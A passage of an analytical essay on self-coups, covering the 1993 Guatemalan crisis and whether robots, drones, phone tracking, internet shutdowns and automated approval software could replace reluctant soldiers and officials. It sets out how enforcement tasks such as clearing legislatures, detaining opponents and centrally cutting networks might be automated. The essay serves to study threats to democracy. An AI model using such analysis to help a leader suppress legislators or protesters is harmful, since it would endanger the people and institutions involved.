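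Some of those reasons came from rivalries inside the army. Hernández-Pico believes hardline officers were behind the coup from the start and told Serrano to impose order or they would take power themselves. They wanted a free hand against the guerrillas and felt threatened by the courts. In January a judge had sentenced a soldier to 30 years for murdering the anthropologist Myrna Mack, and her sister was pursuing a general through the courts. Some observers quoted in The Christian Science Monitor's *Guatemala's Suspension of Democratic Rule Follows Precedent Set by Peru's Fujimori* also saw the dismissal of the judges as a gesture to the military.

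Martínez thinks the initiative was Serrano's, and that the army went along because it had little to lose: it could accept his success, and if he failed, it would decide what happened next. Serrano's own words fit this version better. Bologna reports that Serrano told the ambassadors the officers were getting tired of the unrest and that he had convinced them a self-coup was best. This doesn't settle the matter, because a president trying to look in charge probably wouldn't have said that the officers had pushed him into it.

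Many officers seem to have disliked the coup regardless of who started it. An anonymous group calling itself "The Ethical Officers" told journalists that 90% of officers did not back it, though nobody could check that figure. One military analyst told Martínez that most officers expected the coup to set back their campaign against the guerrillas by ten years, partly because it damaged the country's image abroad. These officers wanted a democratic government for strategic reasons rather than on principle.

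The best-known dissenter was Otto Pérez Molina, an intelligence officer and future president. Martínez writes in *Who's in Charge Here?* that superiors detained Pérez Molina and several mid-level officers for insubordination during the coup. Bologna lists him among the commanders who met foreign envoys on 29 May, so any detention was probably short or came later. De León Carpio afterwards made him chief of the presidential staff, and his faction gained influence in the high command over the following year.

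The commanders met envoys from the Organization of American States (OAS). Its secretary general, João Baena Soares, told the commanders that only a full return to constitutional government was acceptable, and that Guatemala would otherwise face sanctions. The officers listened in silence. García Samayoa then said publicly that the country had to return to constitutional normality as soon as possible. Bologna considers the OAS mission the decisive factor.

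The timing partly supports Bologna, but aid had already stopped four days earlier, and business leaders were also pressing the army. The Los Angeles Times article *Guatemala in Turmoil as Presidency Deal Unravels* (1993) reports that army commanders and business executives brokered the deal to remove Serrano. McCleary's *Dictating Democracy* (1999), a book about the two groups, dates the start of their unity to 1993.

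Economic and diplomatic pressure best explains why the army moved when it did. The army had the court's ruling from the first afternoon, and the factions predated the coup, but the pressure grew daily. It probably worked so quickly because many officers already wanted a reason to drop Serrano. Schwartz (2024), in *Guatemala 2023*, similarly credits a coalition of organised business, civil society and officers who favoured constitutional rule.

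### Espina's three days

Under the deal, Espina was supposed to hold the presidency briefly and resign once Congress had chosen a successor. On 2 June he instead declared himself president and said he had never resigned. García Samayoa backed him and called his presidency a "done deal".

Espina had the defence minister's support and a constitutional claim to succeed Serrano, but he could not take the oath because most deputies stayed away and Congress lacked a quorum. On 4 June public employees went on strike, and the Constitutional Court ruled that Espina's part in the coup disqualified him. It gave Congress 24 hours to elect a president. The army withdrew its support for Espina the same day, after reaching an agreement with an alliance of business groups, unions and political parties.

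Crowds played a larger part against Espina than they had against Serrano, but it is unclear how large. Hernández-Pico puts the march on 3 June at 20,000 to 30,000 people, while Martínez says no demonstration during the crisis drew more than a couple of thousand. The army had already removed Serrano before the march.

On 5 June the deputies chose a new president from two candidates, De León Carpio, whom the police had tried to seize eleven days earlier, and Arturo Herbruger, the 81-year-old head of the electoral tribunal. The army preferred Herbruger. De León Carpio led 64 to 51 in the first round, according to Bologna and Martínez (Hernández-Pico gives 61 to 54). Herbruger then withdrew, and De León Carpio won the second round with 106 votes.

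Espina's failure suggests that even a leader with military backing needed other institutions to accept him. This evidence is limited, because nobody knows how many officers agreed with García Samayoa, and the army made no serious attempt to force the deputies to attend.

### Would Serrano have survived if the army had stayed?

An officer who withdraws support after a week knows much more than one who refuses in advance. In Brazil, Freire Gomes had to guess how Congress and foreign governments would respond to a decree. By the time García Samayoa withdrew support in Guatemala, he had seen how legislators and foreign governments responded, and had seen the currency fall. The army withdrew partly because the coup was going badly, so it is misleading to treat the withdrawal as a separate cause of the failure.

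The army was still pivotal at the last stage. On 31 May Serrano insisted on television that he would not resign, and two days later he was out of the country. If the army had kept supporting him, he would probably have stayed in power through that week. Under the minimal-change rule, though, we would have to keep the aid cuts, the hostile business federation, the electoral tribunal's refusal and the court that met in secret. More guards might have removed the court, but not the other obstacles.

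Serrano had promised to hand over power in January 1996, but he would probably have fallen well before then. His army was divided, and with the Cold War over, Washington had much less use for army-backed regimes. The main reason for doubt is that Guatemala had lived under military regimes for almost three decades before returning to civilian rule in 1986, so a united army might have kept him in office for a good while without a recognised election.

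## Holding buildings, detaining people and dispersing crowds with machines

Serrano's police and soldiers spent a week guarding closed buildings, which is some of the easiest enforcement work to automate, while carrying lawmakers out of a chamber, as Yoon reportedly wanted, is some of the hardest. The danger of a task has little to do with how hard it is to automate. By late 2026 Ukraine was sending armed robots against Russian lines, but there seems to be no public record of a robot picking up an unwilling adult and carrying them outside unharmed.

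The two tasks need different kinds of force. Restraining force stops or moves a person without seriously injuring them, and it takes much more control than lethal force. A machine can find and shoot a target from a distance, but to restrain someone it has to get close, keep hold of a body that twists and pushes back, and ease off when the person gives up or cannot breathe. Police officers do this with their hands, some training and usually the help of a few colleagues, and they still sometimes kill people by accident.

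There is no known case of anyone using Level 2 equipment (whatever is in service anywhere by the end of 2026) against a parliament. The closest examples come from the war in Ukraine, a few police forces and a prison service. Most of the Ukrainian examples are based on claims by the units involved, which have an incentive to publicise their successes.

### Sealing a site

Guards at a closed parliament have to detect everyone who approaches, distinguish members from staff and passers-by, and stop people who ignore a warning. Machines are already good at detecting people.

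South Korea plans to rely on AI-based monitoring at its border with the North, where about 22,000 soldiers guard the front-line outposts. Asia Business Daily reports that the defence ministry wants to cut that number to about 6,000, and that the minister, Ahn Gyu-back, discussed the change at a press briefing on 7 April 2026. Stars and Stripes (2026) gives 2040 as the target date and a shortage of young people as the main reason. The active-duty force shrank from about 560,000 in 2019 to 450,000 in July 2025.

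If the plan works, machines will replace nearly three-quarters of the guards over about 14 years, leaving thousands of soldiers in place. The wider reform keeps conscription, expands mobile response units and seeks around 50,000 technical specialists, according to The Korea Times' *Defense minister pushes military overhaul to address troop shortage* (2026). Presumably someone will still have to respond in person when a camera detects an intruder. The ministry is also well short of the chips needed for such a system and has no data centre to house more.

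South Korea's army is rebuilding some demolished border posts with drones and remote-controlled weapons, according to Asia Business Daily's *Accelerated Restoration of Demolished GPs*. A border is easier to guard than a parliament, because almost nobody has a legitimate reason to approach the fence at night and soldiers may treat anyone who crosses it as an enemy. Most people outside a parliament in a capital have every right to be there. Remote-controlled weapons at a parliament would keep out only people who believed that somebody would fire them at lawmakers.

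The robots that come closest to policing a public place by themselves direct traffic in Chinese cities. Fifteen have worked in Hangzhou since May 2026. AsiaOne's *China puts robocops on traffic duty, minus the arrest powers* (2026) reports that they move between preset positions without remote control from 7:00 to 18:00 and warn e-bike riders who aren't wearing helmets. Their maker, SUPCON, says that nearly 50 were working in about eight cities by August, and that monthly cases of helmetless riding and of vehicles crossing stop lines fell by more than 40%. Reuters, which wrote the story, could not verify the figures. Rain and strong sunlight can interfere with the robots' sensors.

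These robots have no guns or power of arrest, and human officers still do the enforcing, as Popa (2026) notes in *China's robot traffic police can do almost everything except stop you*. A humanoid model did similar work at the Hangzhou Marathon in November, patrolling preset routes and issuing warnings, according to Zhang (2026) in *Humanoid robot traffic police on duty at 2026 Hangzhou Marathon*. A lawmaker on the way to an emergency vote has much more reason to ignore a warning than a rider politely told to wear a helmet, who gives up little by complying.

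Leaders have long been able to block crowds with physical barriers, which, like machines, cannot disobey. When farmers marched on New Delhi in February 2024, Indian police put metal and concrete barricades across the highways, as DW's *India* (2024) reports. But somebody still has to deliver the barricades and deal with the people who climb over them.

Cameras, patrol robots and barriers together could replace most of the guards who only watch. They would have helped less at the gates in Seoul, where the police had contradictory instructions and did not know whom to let in, because a machine given the same instructions would have done no better.

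### Clearing a room

Clearing a chamber means taking hold of people who link arms, lie down or cling to the furniture, and getting them through a door without breaking any bones.

The clearest public example of a robot overpowering someone comes from a hotel in Lubbock, Texas, in September 2024. Felix Delarosa had barricaded himself in a room and was firing at police. A sniper shot him, and the police then sent in a bomb-disposal robot, according to JOE (2024). Delarosa threw a sheet over it. Counter-IED Report's *Texas* describes how the operator shook the sheet off, released tear gas into the room, waited for Delarosa to crawl out through the broken window, and pinned him by driving the robot on top of him. Human officers then took him to an ambulance, according to The Nightly's *Police robot outsmarts suspect and runs him over during standoff in Texas*.

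The standoff with one man, who already had a bullet wound, lasted almost two hours and involved negotiators, a sniper and a SWAT team. The robot was useful because it spared officers the risk of approaching an armed man. Lawmakers in a chamber are unarmed, so the robot would lose that advantage, and it is a heavy machine that restrains people by parking on them. Yoon's forces would have had to remove 40 people to break the majority in Seoul.

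Robots can carry people who cooperate. In spring 2026, Ukrainian operators sent a ground robot to fetch 77-year-old Antonina Horuzha from Lyman, near the front. Wilkins (2026), in *Wild Video Shows Ukrainian Troops Evacuate Babushka With a Military Robot*, reports that they had attached a scrap of blanket with the message "grandma, sit down", and she did. The same robot could not have moved anyone who refused to sit.

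Humanoid robots should eventually suit this work better, because they have arms and can use doors and stairs built for people, but so far they have been used or planned for other tasks. Wilkins mentions two that an American company sent to Ukraine for reconnaissance in early 2026. Singapore wants humanoids working alongside its officers by 2028. Sun (2026), in *AI humanoid robots to be deployed with Home Team officers by 2028*, lists the likely uses, none of which involves restraining anyone: handling chemical leaks, examining blast sites, resupplying ambulances and searching prison cells. The minister in charge, Edwin Tong, says the aim is to support officers and leave them the work that needs empathy and judgement.

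AI software is improving quickly, so a robot that can gently drag a struggling adult out of a room may arrive sooner than these plans suggest. It would still need hardware that does not crush people when the software makes a mistake, and a government would have to buy hundreds of these robots.

Tear gas could empty a room without anyone having to carry people out, as it did in Lubbock. But police have had tear gas for decades, so the machine would add very little new ability. It would matter mainly because it would release the gas when officers might not. Gas in a crowded chamber with barricaded doors could also injure a lot of people, which Kwak and his officers said they wanted to avoid.

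### Taking and holding a person

Machines have a much better record of getting people to surrender. In the summer of 2025, Ukraine's 3rd Assault Brigade attacked a Russian position in Kharkiv Oblast with flying drones and ground robots carrying explosives. As a robot approached a wrecked dugout, the Russians wrote on cardboard that they wanted to surrender. Drones then guided the two survivors to Ukrainian lines, according to Militarnyi's *Ukrainian Ground Drones Storm Russian Position, Take Prisoners in Battlefield First*. Euromaidan Press' *First battlefield capitulation to robots* reports that infantry entered the position only after the surrender.

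United24 Media reports that more than 100 Russian soldiers surrendered to Ukrainian drone units the following winter, including three who gave up to an armed ground robot in late January. Kottasová and Vlasova (2026), in *Ukraine says it forced 250 Russian soldiers to surrender in daring operation*, describe how Ukraine's army dropped armed robots more than ten kilometres behind Russian lines in the autumn of 2026 and steered them from distant command centres. Ukraine says the wider operation led to the capture of more than 250 troops. CNN could not verify this, although some prominent Russian military bloggers complained about the command failures and supply shortages behind the surrenders.

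Drones could follow surrendering soldiers and show them the way, but people then took all of these prisoners into custody and held them. The video of the large surrender shows Ukrainian soldiers guarding a long file of men and making them hold a roll call.

The prisoners also had unusually strong reasons to cooperate. Some of the 250 said they had been eating bark and grass and drinking from puddles. The two in Kharkiv Oblast had just seen their position blown up and could escape by surrendering. An opposition leader at home in the capital has food, lawyers and supporters, and would lose a great deal by surrendering to a drone.

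Detention relies mainly on walls and locks, but guards still have to search, feed and move prisoners, and step in when they fight. Singapore's prison service planned to start a three-month trial in October 2026 of a robot that intervenes in fights. *Robots to be deployed to stop fights in Singapore prisons* (Mujibah, 2026) describes a 510 kg machine that streams video to officers, tells prisoners to move, and fires pepper spray up to five metres at those who disobey. It is meant to do this for about 20 seconds, until officers arrive. It cannot yet detect a fight and respond by itself, so somebody has to control it remotely.

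A prison is a nearly ideal setting for such a robot, because the inmates are known, the yards are level and staff are close by. If the robot's job even there is to give officers an extra 20 seconds, machines are still far from being able to hold people without guards.

Robots might not matter much for detaining a short list of politicians, because this takes few people. Bolsonaro's circle easily found six soldiers for the operation against Moraes. A drone might have followed De León Carpio over the rooftops of Guatemala City, but someone would still have had to catch him.

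### Dispersing a crowd

Dispersing a crowd means getting hundreds or thousands of people to leave and then stopping them from coming back. Drones have helped with the first part since at least 2018, when Israeli forces used them to drop tear gas on protesters at the Gaza border.

Lethal in Disguise, a project on the health effects of crowd-control weapons, says those drones gassed violent and peaceful protesters alike, and that the peaceful ones included children and older people. A United Nations inquiry found that a drone had dropped gas on a clearly marked field hospital. Israeli forces also killed about 200 Palestinian protesters with live ammunition, so they evidently did not treat gas from the air as a substitute for shooting. In 2022 Israeli police used the same kind of drone against Israeli citizens in the Negev.

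India offers a better test of whether the crowd goes home. Euronews' *Police fire tear gas from drones at Indian farmers' protest* reports that in February 2024 police used drones to fire tear gas at farmers near Shambhu, on the border between the states of Punjab and Haryana. The farmers flew kites to tangle the drones in the strings and bring them down, according to The News Minute. One farmer told The Tribune that this had worked, though he was not a neutral source. Rediff's *Farmers' stir* (2024) reports that a senior official in Punjab asked Haryana to stop sending its drones over Punjab's territory.

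Many farmers stayed at the border for more than a year. In March 2025, police detained hundreds of them and bulldozed their camps, according to *India detains protesting farmers, camps bulldozed* (Fatimah, 2025). The Tribune (2025) reported more than 5,000 officers at the two main protest sites and quoted a police commander who said that the farmers had not resisted. An order by the Supreme Court of India (2025) records a statement that the authorities had cleared the sites without force, which seems hard to reconcile with hundreds of detentions.

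The drones and barricades probably helped keep the farmers out of Delhi, which was the immediate aim, but they did not end the protest. Ending it took thousands of police, who arrived when the farmers had been camping for a year and many were probably tired.

Police in Los Angeles use drones at protests mainly to watch. The Intercept (2026) found from flight records that police launched drones at least 31 times over a protest on 31 January 2026 and 32 times over another on 28 March. At the March protest, the crowd ignored repeated orders to leave. According to LAPD's *Chief of Police Statement*, teams of officers then surrounded a group of protesters, and police made 72 arrests in all. The drones may have shown officers where to go, but they did not reduce the need for officers to surround and arrest people.

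A self-coup may depend on clearing a street for an hour, though, which is a different problem from clearing it for a year. Drones can drop gas that scatters people for a short time, and a remote operator doesn't have to push through the crowd or look anyone in the face. Of the four physical tasks, dispersing a crowd is the one where existing machines come closest to replacing reluctant people without killing anyone, provided that the crowd is outdoors, doesn't bring the drones down with kites and doesn't come back.

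### Operators, mechanics and passers-by

Almost all of these machines have a human operator. Wilkins reports that the vast majority of robots on both sides in Ukraine are remote-controlled, and the one that collected Horuzha needed a separate drone overhead to guide it. South Korea's ministry plans to make about 60,000 military drones by 2029, having first said 110,000, and to train 500,000 "drone warriors", according to Asharq Al-Awsat's *SKorea Says to Train 500,000 'Drone Warriors' to Counter NKorea*. That is about eight trained people per drone, though the ratio doesn't show how many operators a drone needs, because the ministry wants every conscript to learn. The plan still relies on soldiers.

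Machines also need people to rescue them. Ukraine's ground robots made 31,398 runs in October 2026, or about a thousand a day. *Ukrainian combat robot gets stuck in mud near Russian border* (Mukhina, 2026) describes one that stayed stuck until two locals on bicycles found a rope and pulled it out. Demonstrators outside a parliament could not be relied on to help a robot that broke down among them.

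Robots can do a great deal of fighting without soldiers, but they can also lose. In November 2026 Ukraine sent 28 armed robots and no soldiers against Russian lines, and Russian drones defeated them. Axe (2026), in *Ukraine just sent 28 armed robots at Russian lines with zero soldiers*, thinks the loss will not matter much because Ukraine is building ground robots by the tens of thousands. That is a fair point about a long war, but a president attempting a self-coup has only a day or two, and an army unit that opposes him may have its own drones.

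All four tasks therefore still need people at Level 2, but fewer of them. A president might find 50 reliable operators more easily than 500 reliable infantrymen, and the operators would work away from the crowd. We don't know how much that distance would matter. The soldiers in Seoul held back partly because they could see the people they would have hurt, and operators would also see those people on a screen.

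### Would a threat to kill be enough?

So far the comparison rests on the assumption that the leader wants to avoid serious injuries. If he doesn't care about them, an armed robot that cannot carry anyone out of a chamber might still clear it by frightening everyone into leaving.

The surrenders in Ukraine make this a serious objection because they show that people will obey an armed machine they believe will kill them. A robot's threat may also be more believable than a soldier's. The Assembly security officer Park You-soo could tell that the soldiers in Seoul were holding back, and a machine would have given no such sign. The threat also would not have to work on everyone, since the vote in Seoul would have failed if about a fifth of the members had left.

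However, the Russian soldiers believed the threat because similar machines had been killing people around them for years, and lawmakers would have no such experience. Many would assume that no president would order a massacre on live television, and those who had climbed a wall at midnight to get in would be among the least likely to run. They might also vote faster. If enough of them stayed, the leader would have to carry out the threat or show that it was empty.

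A remote-controlled robot also deters members of parliament only if they believe its operator is willing to fire on them. A fully autonomous machine would not need a willing operator, but its makers would have had to build it to kill unarmed civilians on command.

The usual reply to the objection is that bloodshed would turn the police, the leader's allies and the public against him. There is some evidence that deaths bring people onto the streets. The People's Archive of Rural India recorded that people came to the farmers' camp at Shambhu for a candlelight march in memory of Shubhkaran Singh, a 22-year-old who died following a clash with security forces in February 2024. In Minneapolis, protesters clashed with federal agents on 24 January 2026, hours after the fatal shooting of Alex Pretti, according to Human Rights Watch. A week later, thousands marched in Los Angeles against deportation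 raids and the violence in Minneapolis.

But a government can face more protesters without losing its police. Neither of these deaths brought down a government or was part of a self-coup. Peru is a counterexample, at least in the short run, because the armed forces did not abandon Boluarte after soldiers killed protesters in Ayacucho. Guatemala's army had killed far more people over decades without losing its hold on the state.

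The reply is stronger when the victims are lawmakers. The protesters in Ayacucho were far from the capital and had few friends in the officer corps. Members of parliament are nationally known and have colleagues in the president's own party and relatives in business and the civil service. If Chin and Wright are right about how much military and party elites matter, killing legislators would probably frighten some of those elites into defecting. It could also frighten them into silence, and there are too few cases to tell which is more common.

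Using machines might also change who is blamed for a shooting. A president whose soldiers open fire can say that a nervous conscript panicked. If a robot opens fire, he can say that it malfunctioned, but investigators would probably ask who sent an armed robot into a parliament and why. With no soldier there to share the responsibility, more of it would fall on the person who gave the order.

A backlash would also take time. A threat can empty a room in minutes, but officers and ministers may need days to decide to withdraw their support, and by then a president might have closed the legislature and arrested its leaders. He would have to choose between machines too weak to clear the chamber gently and machines that could clear it by means that might drive away his remaining supporters. How much that risk would deter him depends on how many of those supporters he still needs. With Level 2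 equipment, he needs commanders, operators and technicians to come back to work the next morning, after seeing what the machines did.

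## Locating people, cutting communications and granting approvals with software

Software can do much of the work of finding people, cutting networks and approving orders, because these tasks mostly involve information. Intelligence agencies have been able to locate a lawmaker's phone for years, but no robot in service can carry a struggling lawmaker out of a chamber. Somebody still has to give the software access to a phone network or a database, and that person may refuse.

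### Finding people

A mobile phone connects to nearby antennas, so the network operator knows roughly where it is. Police in a democracy usually have to ask the operator's staff for that information, often with a judge's permission, so getting it depends on people outside the police.

Brazil's intelligence agency, Abin, had software that let it locate phones without court approval. *Bolsonaro administration spied on 1,800 opponents, investigators say*, from *The Brazilian Report*, describes FirstMile, a program from the Israeli company Cognyte that could locate up to 10,000 phones every 12 months. The government paid about $1 million for it in late 2018, before Bolsonaro took office, to use in a federal security operation in Rio de Janeiro, but much of the illegal monitoring took place in Brasília. In October 2023 police arrested two Abin officials while investigating the use of phone location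 systems without court approval, according to JURIST's *Brazil police arrest two intelligence officials for using phone hacking tools* (2023).

Police found at least 33,000 cases of illegal monitoring by Abin during Bolsonaro's presidency, even though the employees responsible had erased most of the computer records. Brazil Reports' *Police identify 33,000 illegal cell phone monitoring during Bolsonaro government* says that 1,800 uses of FirstMile were aimed at politicians, journalists, lawyers, Supreme Court judges and other opponents. One person on the list shared a name with the Supreme Court judge Alexandre de Moraes. Investigators suspect that Moraes was the real target, so somebody may have tracked the wrong man. A later police report named Bolsonaro as the main beneficiary of the scheme, according to Reuters' *Bolsonaro was main beneficiary in illegal surveillance scheme, Brazil police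 allege* (2025).

Bolsonaro inherited a tracking system, FirstMile, that an earlier government had bought for police work, so he did not have to persuade anyone to buy one for a coup. Using it still depended on a small group of Abin employees and a director close to his family. There seems to be no public evidence that the soldiers who followed Moraes in December 2022 used FirstMile.

Face recognition software compares faces in camera footage with stored photographs and returns likely matches, which a person should check. It needs cameras in the right places and access to their footage, which may belong to a city, a transport company or a shop.

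Hungary's parliament effectively banned Pride marches in March 2025 and let police use face recognition to identify people who attended. Tens of thousands marched through Budapest that June anyway. The usual penalty was only a fine, and people might be more cautious if they expected prison.

A self-coup's most important targets are often easy to find without tracking software. Lee Jae-myung was livestreaming his journey to parliament, and everyone knew where the other lawmakers were going. Tracking would have been more useful against the less visible people on the Seoul arrest list, whom the police chief declined to help locate. It would also be more useful after the first night, when opponents go into hiding, as De León Carpio did in Guatemala. People who expect to be tracked can leave their phones at home, but that makes it harder for them to organise.

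### Who carries out a shutdown

A government can order every telecommunications company to stop service, or block traffic at a point they all depend on. The first method involves many more people.

*Rising repression meets global resistance* (Rosson and Anthonio, 2026), published by the digital rights group Access Now, reports that six major carriers carried out a shutdown in Tripoli during protests in May 2025. In Afghanistan that September, at least four providers warned customers that they would suspend services on government orders, according to Afghanistan International's *Afghanistan Plunged Into Blackout After Nationwide Telecom, Internet Shutdown* (2025). An official quoted by Dawn expected the cut to proceed gradually across 8,000 to 9,000 telecommunications towers. Managers and engineers at each company could in theory refuse or stall, but a company with a government licence and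 staff in the country has strong reasons to comply.

Iran needs far fewer people to cooperate. Most of its international traffic passes through a gateway run by the state-owned Telecommunication Infrastructure Company. *A Multi-Perspective Study of the Internet Shutdown in Iran* (Sadeghi Jahromi and Jaskolka, 2026) explains that the company can silently discard traffic there, so the individual networks do not have to do anything. In January 2026 the number of devices visible from abroad fell by 98.7% on state telecoms networks, 95.5% on commercial internet providers and 94.4% on mobile networks. Such similar falls on separately run networks point to central control.

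*Iran's January 2026 Internet Shutdown* (Aceto, Persico and Pescapè, 2026) reports that Iran's shutdowns have become more centralised since November 2019, when providers used different methods to disconnect users. By June 2025 the government could cut international traffic by about 90% through filtering that *Iran's Stealth Internet Blackout* (Aryapour, 2025) traced to a central border gateway. By then the government had largely removed the providers' own staff from the process. This may be the clearest real example of technology reducing the number of people needed for an enforcement task, and it did not require advanced AI.

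Even Iran's centralised shutdown took two and a quarter hours. On 8 January 2026 the country's main internet traffic began to fall sharply at 16:30 UTC and had nearly stopped by 18:45. The vote in Seoul came two hours and 35 minutes after Yoon's declaration, so a shutdown that began with his speech and took as long as Iran's would have finished about 20 minutes before the vote. A partial loss of service could have slowed lawmakers and the crowd much earlier. South Korea also has three competing mobile operators, so Yoon would have needed several companies to cooperate.

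### What shutdowns do to protests

Rosson and Anthonio count at least 313 shutdowns in 52 countries in 2025, up from 304 the year before. The total includes blocks on individual apps as well as national blackouts. Sixty-four of the shutdowns came during protests or political instability, and the authorities publicly acknowledged only a third of those.

Governments evidently like shutdowns, but it is much harder to tell whether shutdowns stop protests. Governments tend to cut networks when they already fear a large protest, so simply comparing protests with and without shutdowns would be misleading.

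Iran's government cut communications but still needed a large number of people who were willing to shoot protesters. From 29 December 2025, users reported local cuts and slowdowns in areas where people were protesting, yet the protests continued, and the government imposed a nationwide shutdown on 8 January. The protests ended through a violent crackdown in which thousands died and security forces detained tens of thousands, according to OPB's *Iranians are back online after a monthslong shutdown but face heavy restrictions* (2026). The shutdown probably made it harder for protesters to coordinate and for outsiders to see the killing.

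Tanzania had a five-day national blackout from 29 October 2025, during another deadly crackdown. People recorded the violence anyway. An activist told Rosson and Anthonio that her contacts got the material out in small batches and that it became important evidence once the blackout ended.

A president attempting a self-coup might only need to slow the opposition for one night. Lee's livestream brought people to the Assembly within hours, and word of mouth would probably have brought fewer of them in time. But everyone would also notice a sudden loss of service and know that something was wrong.

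### Cutting off one's own government

Afghanistan's nationwide shutdown lasted about 48 hours. AFP's *Error 404* (2025) describes paralysed banks, grounded planes and chaotic hospitals. The official who had described the plan beforehand also warned, "There isn't any other way or system to communicate".

An official quoted in Afghanistan International's *Internet Restored On Prime Minister's Orders, Says Taliban Official* (2025) said that the Taliban's supreme leader had ordered the internet shutdown and the prime minister had ordered the restoration. The UN's *Out of reach* (2025) reports that the authorities gave no official reason for the shutdown. If the official is right, the government could not tolerate its own blackout for more than two days, even though it faced no elections and little organised opposition in the capital.

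Iran has tried to avoid this problem by building the National Information Network, a domestic network that can keep government services running when the international connection is down. It has not always worked that way:

| Shutdown | Who carried it out | Effect on the government's own work |
|---|---|---|
| Afghanistan, 29 September–1 October 2025 | Several telecoms companies, on government orders | Disrupted government offices, banks, customs and flights |
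| Iran, 8–25 January 2026 | Mainly the state gateway company | At first also cut the domestic network, landlines and privileged SIM cards |
| Iran, 1 March–26 May 2026 | Mainly the state gateway company | Disruption reached officials' SIM cards, government platforms and banking from 13 March |

The privileged cards are "white" SIMs, which give senior officials access to the global internet, according to Sentinel Colorado. Filter.Watch's *Is Iran Bracing for a Repeat of January?* (2026) reported the disruption in March, when Iran was also under bombardment, so it is difficult to say how much of the damage the government did to itself.

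The longer shutdown also caused direct losses of $30–40 million a day, according to an estimate by a member of Iran's Chamber of Commerce, which would come to roughly $2.6–3.4 billion over 86 days. Euronews' *Tehran's tiered internet leaves most Iranians in the dark 82 days on* (2026) gives a less precise figure of more than $1 billion. The government responded by giving some officials and businesses access while leaving most people without it.

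A central switch reduces the staff needed to cut communications, but giving selected users access means bringing some of them back. Aceto and colleagues describe a pilot scheme at the Tehran Chamber of Commerce in which somebody had to decide who qualified. Applicants had to prove their identity in person, register fixed internet addresses and sign a pledge not to misuse the connection.

A self-coup leader would have the same problem and less time to solve it. Yoon gave many of his orders by phone. If he had shut down ordinary phones, he would have needed separate lines to everyone he was trying to command, including officials who had not expected to take part. A country can build such lines in advance, but a president who decides on martial law at short notice has to use the ones that already exist.

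### Satellite links

Satellite services such as Starlink can bypass a national gateway because a terminal on the ground connects directly to satellites. But governments shut down satellite internet too. Rosson and Anthonio recorded 14 such shutdowns in seven countries in 2025, up from four in 2024.

In January 2026 Iran jammed Starlink in parts of Tehran. Users in some areas lost up to 40% of their data packets, according to Euronews (2026). At that level, short messages could still get through, but video calls could not. Filter.Watch (2026) cites another estimate of 30–80% packet loss, as well as field reports suggesting that the jammers were portable or mounted on vehicles.

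Blocking satellite connections takes much more labour than discarding traffic at a gateway. People have to move the jammers, and security forces also searched homes in Tehran for satellite dishes. Chatham House's *Iran's internet shutdown signals a new stage of digital isolation* (2026) adds that the jammers degraded text messages and mobile signals, so they could interfere with the security forces' own phones.

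Tech Policy Press reported that Starlink remained one of the few ways to get information out of Iran. But most people do not own a terminal, and using one in Iran can lead to prison. Satellite links therefore weaken a shutdown mainly by letting a few people send out messages and evidence. They would be less useful for calling thousands of people to a parliament, unless someone inside the blackout could pass the message on by other means.

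### When software approves by rule

The best recent evidence about automated approvals comes from a dispute over tax records in the United States, which began when officials refused a request they considered illegal. The dispute was unrelated to a self-coup.

In June 2025 Andrew De Mello, the acting general counsel of the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), refused to give Immigration and Customs Enforcement (ICE) the addresses of 7.3 million taxpayers. To get them, ICE had to confirm, among other things, that each person was under active criminal investigation. A former senior IRS official told ProPublica that 7 million real investigations was "a fantasy". The administration forced De Mello out two days after he refused. His predecessor had also refused to provide taxpayer data and lost the job.

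Meanwhile, IRS engineers were preparing a system to handle such requests automatically. ProPublica obtained the blueprint:

1. The immigration authorities send a spreadsheet with names, previous addresses, the relevant criminal statute and other required details.
2. The software rejects entries with missing information.
3. It tries to match the remaining entries to taxpayers.
4. It returns the latest address for each match.

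The blueprint set no limit on the number or frequency of requests, and the software could not check whether an investigation was real.

ICE then requested 1.28 million records, and the IRS released 47,289 addresses (about 3.7%). FedScoop's *IRS broke the law more than 40K times by sharing addresses* reports that only 4,594 of these involved a proper address match. For the other 42,695, the only check was whether the address contained any five- or nine-digit number that could pass for a postal code. Techdirt reports that, according to the judge, an address reading "Don't Care 12345" would have passed.

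In September 2026, an appeals court upheld an order blocking the practice. Judge Cornelia Pillard wrote that it "automates the review of millions of records without any individual review" (Raymond, 2026, *IRS under Trump unlawfully shared taxpayer info with immigration authorities, court rules*). In a separate case in February, an appeals court had let the agencies continue sharing data.

De Mello could see from the whole request that the number of supposed investigations was absurd. Software that checks one row at a time could miss this, because each row may look ordinary. A programmer could add a limit on the total, but someone has to foresee the problem and be allowed to add the limit.

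The case also gives some support to the worry that automation moves refusals to an earlier stage, where they are easier to overcome. Several engineers and lawyers understood what the system was for and avoided the project because they feared personal legal consequences, but others built it. The lower court's order stopped further releases only after ICE had received the 47,289 addresses. Court review that takes months can protect taxpayers from later requests, but it is too slow to reopen a parliament on the night it is closed.

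One disadvantage for a leader is that software can leave a precise record. The judge could count 42,695 unlawful disclosures. If a commander approves an illegal order by phone, the only record may be two people's conflicting memories of the call. Staff can erase software records, as Abin's employees tried to do, but that requires more people willing to break the law.

### Flights, lawyers and deployment orders

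The same distinction between a complete form and a legitimate request applies to military approvals:

| Approval | What a simple rule can check | What a wary person might ask |
|---|---|---|
| Airspace clearance | Route, conflicting flights and whether the request states a purpose | Is the stated purpose true? |
| Legal review | Whether the order cites a law and names an alleged crime | Does the law really permit this? |
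| Deployment order | The sender's authority and the unit's availability | Why are soldiers going to parliament? |
| Logistics | Available stock and the unit's entitlement to it | Why does this drill need live ammunition? |

In some cases, a rule could obstruct a self-coup as well as a person could. When the special forces failed to explain their flights over Seoul, Colonel Kim Moon-sang refused clearance. Software that required a stated purpose would also have rejected the request, and repeated phone calls from superiors could not have changed that decision. But it might have accepted a false purpose, such as "training". If the rule had required only a route and a valid unit number, the software would have cleared the helicopters immediately.

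The legal officers in Seoul raised a problem that is harder to handle with a rule. Colonel Yoon Bi-na said an order to search the election commission had to name an alleged crime, and software could check for that. She also raised a constitutional objection, which a simple program could not settle by checking for a blank field, though someone could write a specific rule against military searches of election authorities.

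Much depends on who can change the rules. A defence ministry might program a ban on unannounced flights to parliament, and a president might then order an administrator to remove it. The ban would then depend on whether the administrator obeyed, and the administrator would probably be less visible than the colonel and have less experience of refusing orders. Emergency overrides also leave the decision to a person. Armed forces have good reasons to include them, since an air defence mission cannot wait for someone to correct a form.

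Current language models can read an order, compare it with the law and detect that a supposed drill would land troops beside a parliament during a political crisis. They might therefore catch some illegal orders that a fixed rule would allow. But their answers might not be binding, because a commander could treat them as advice.

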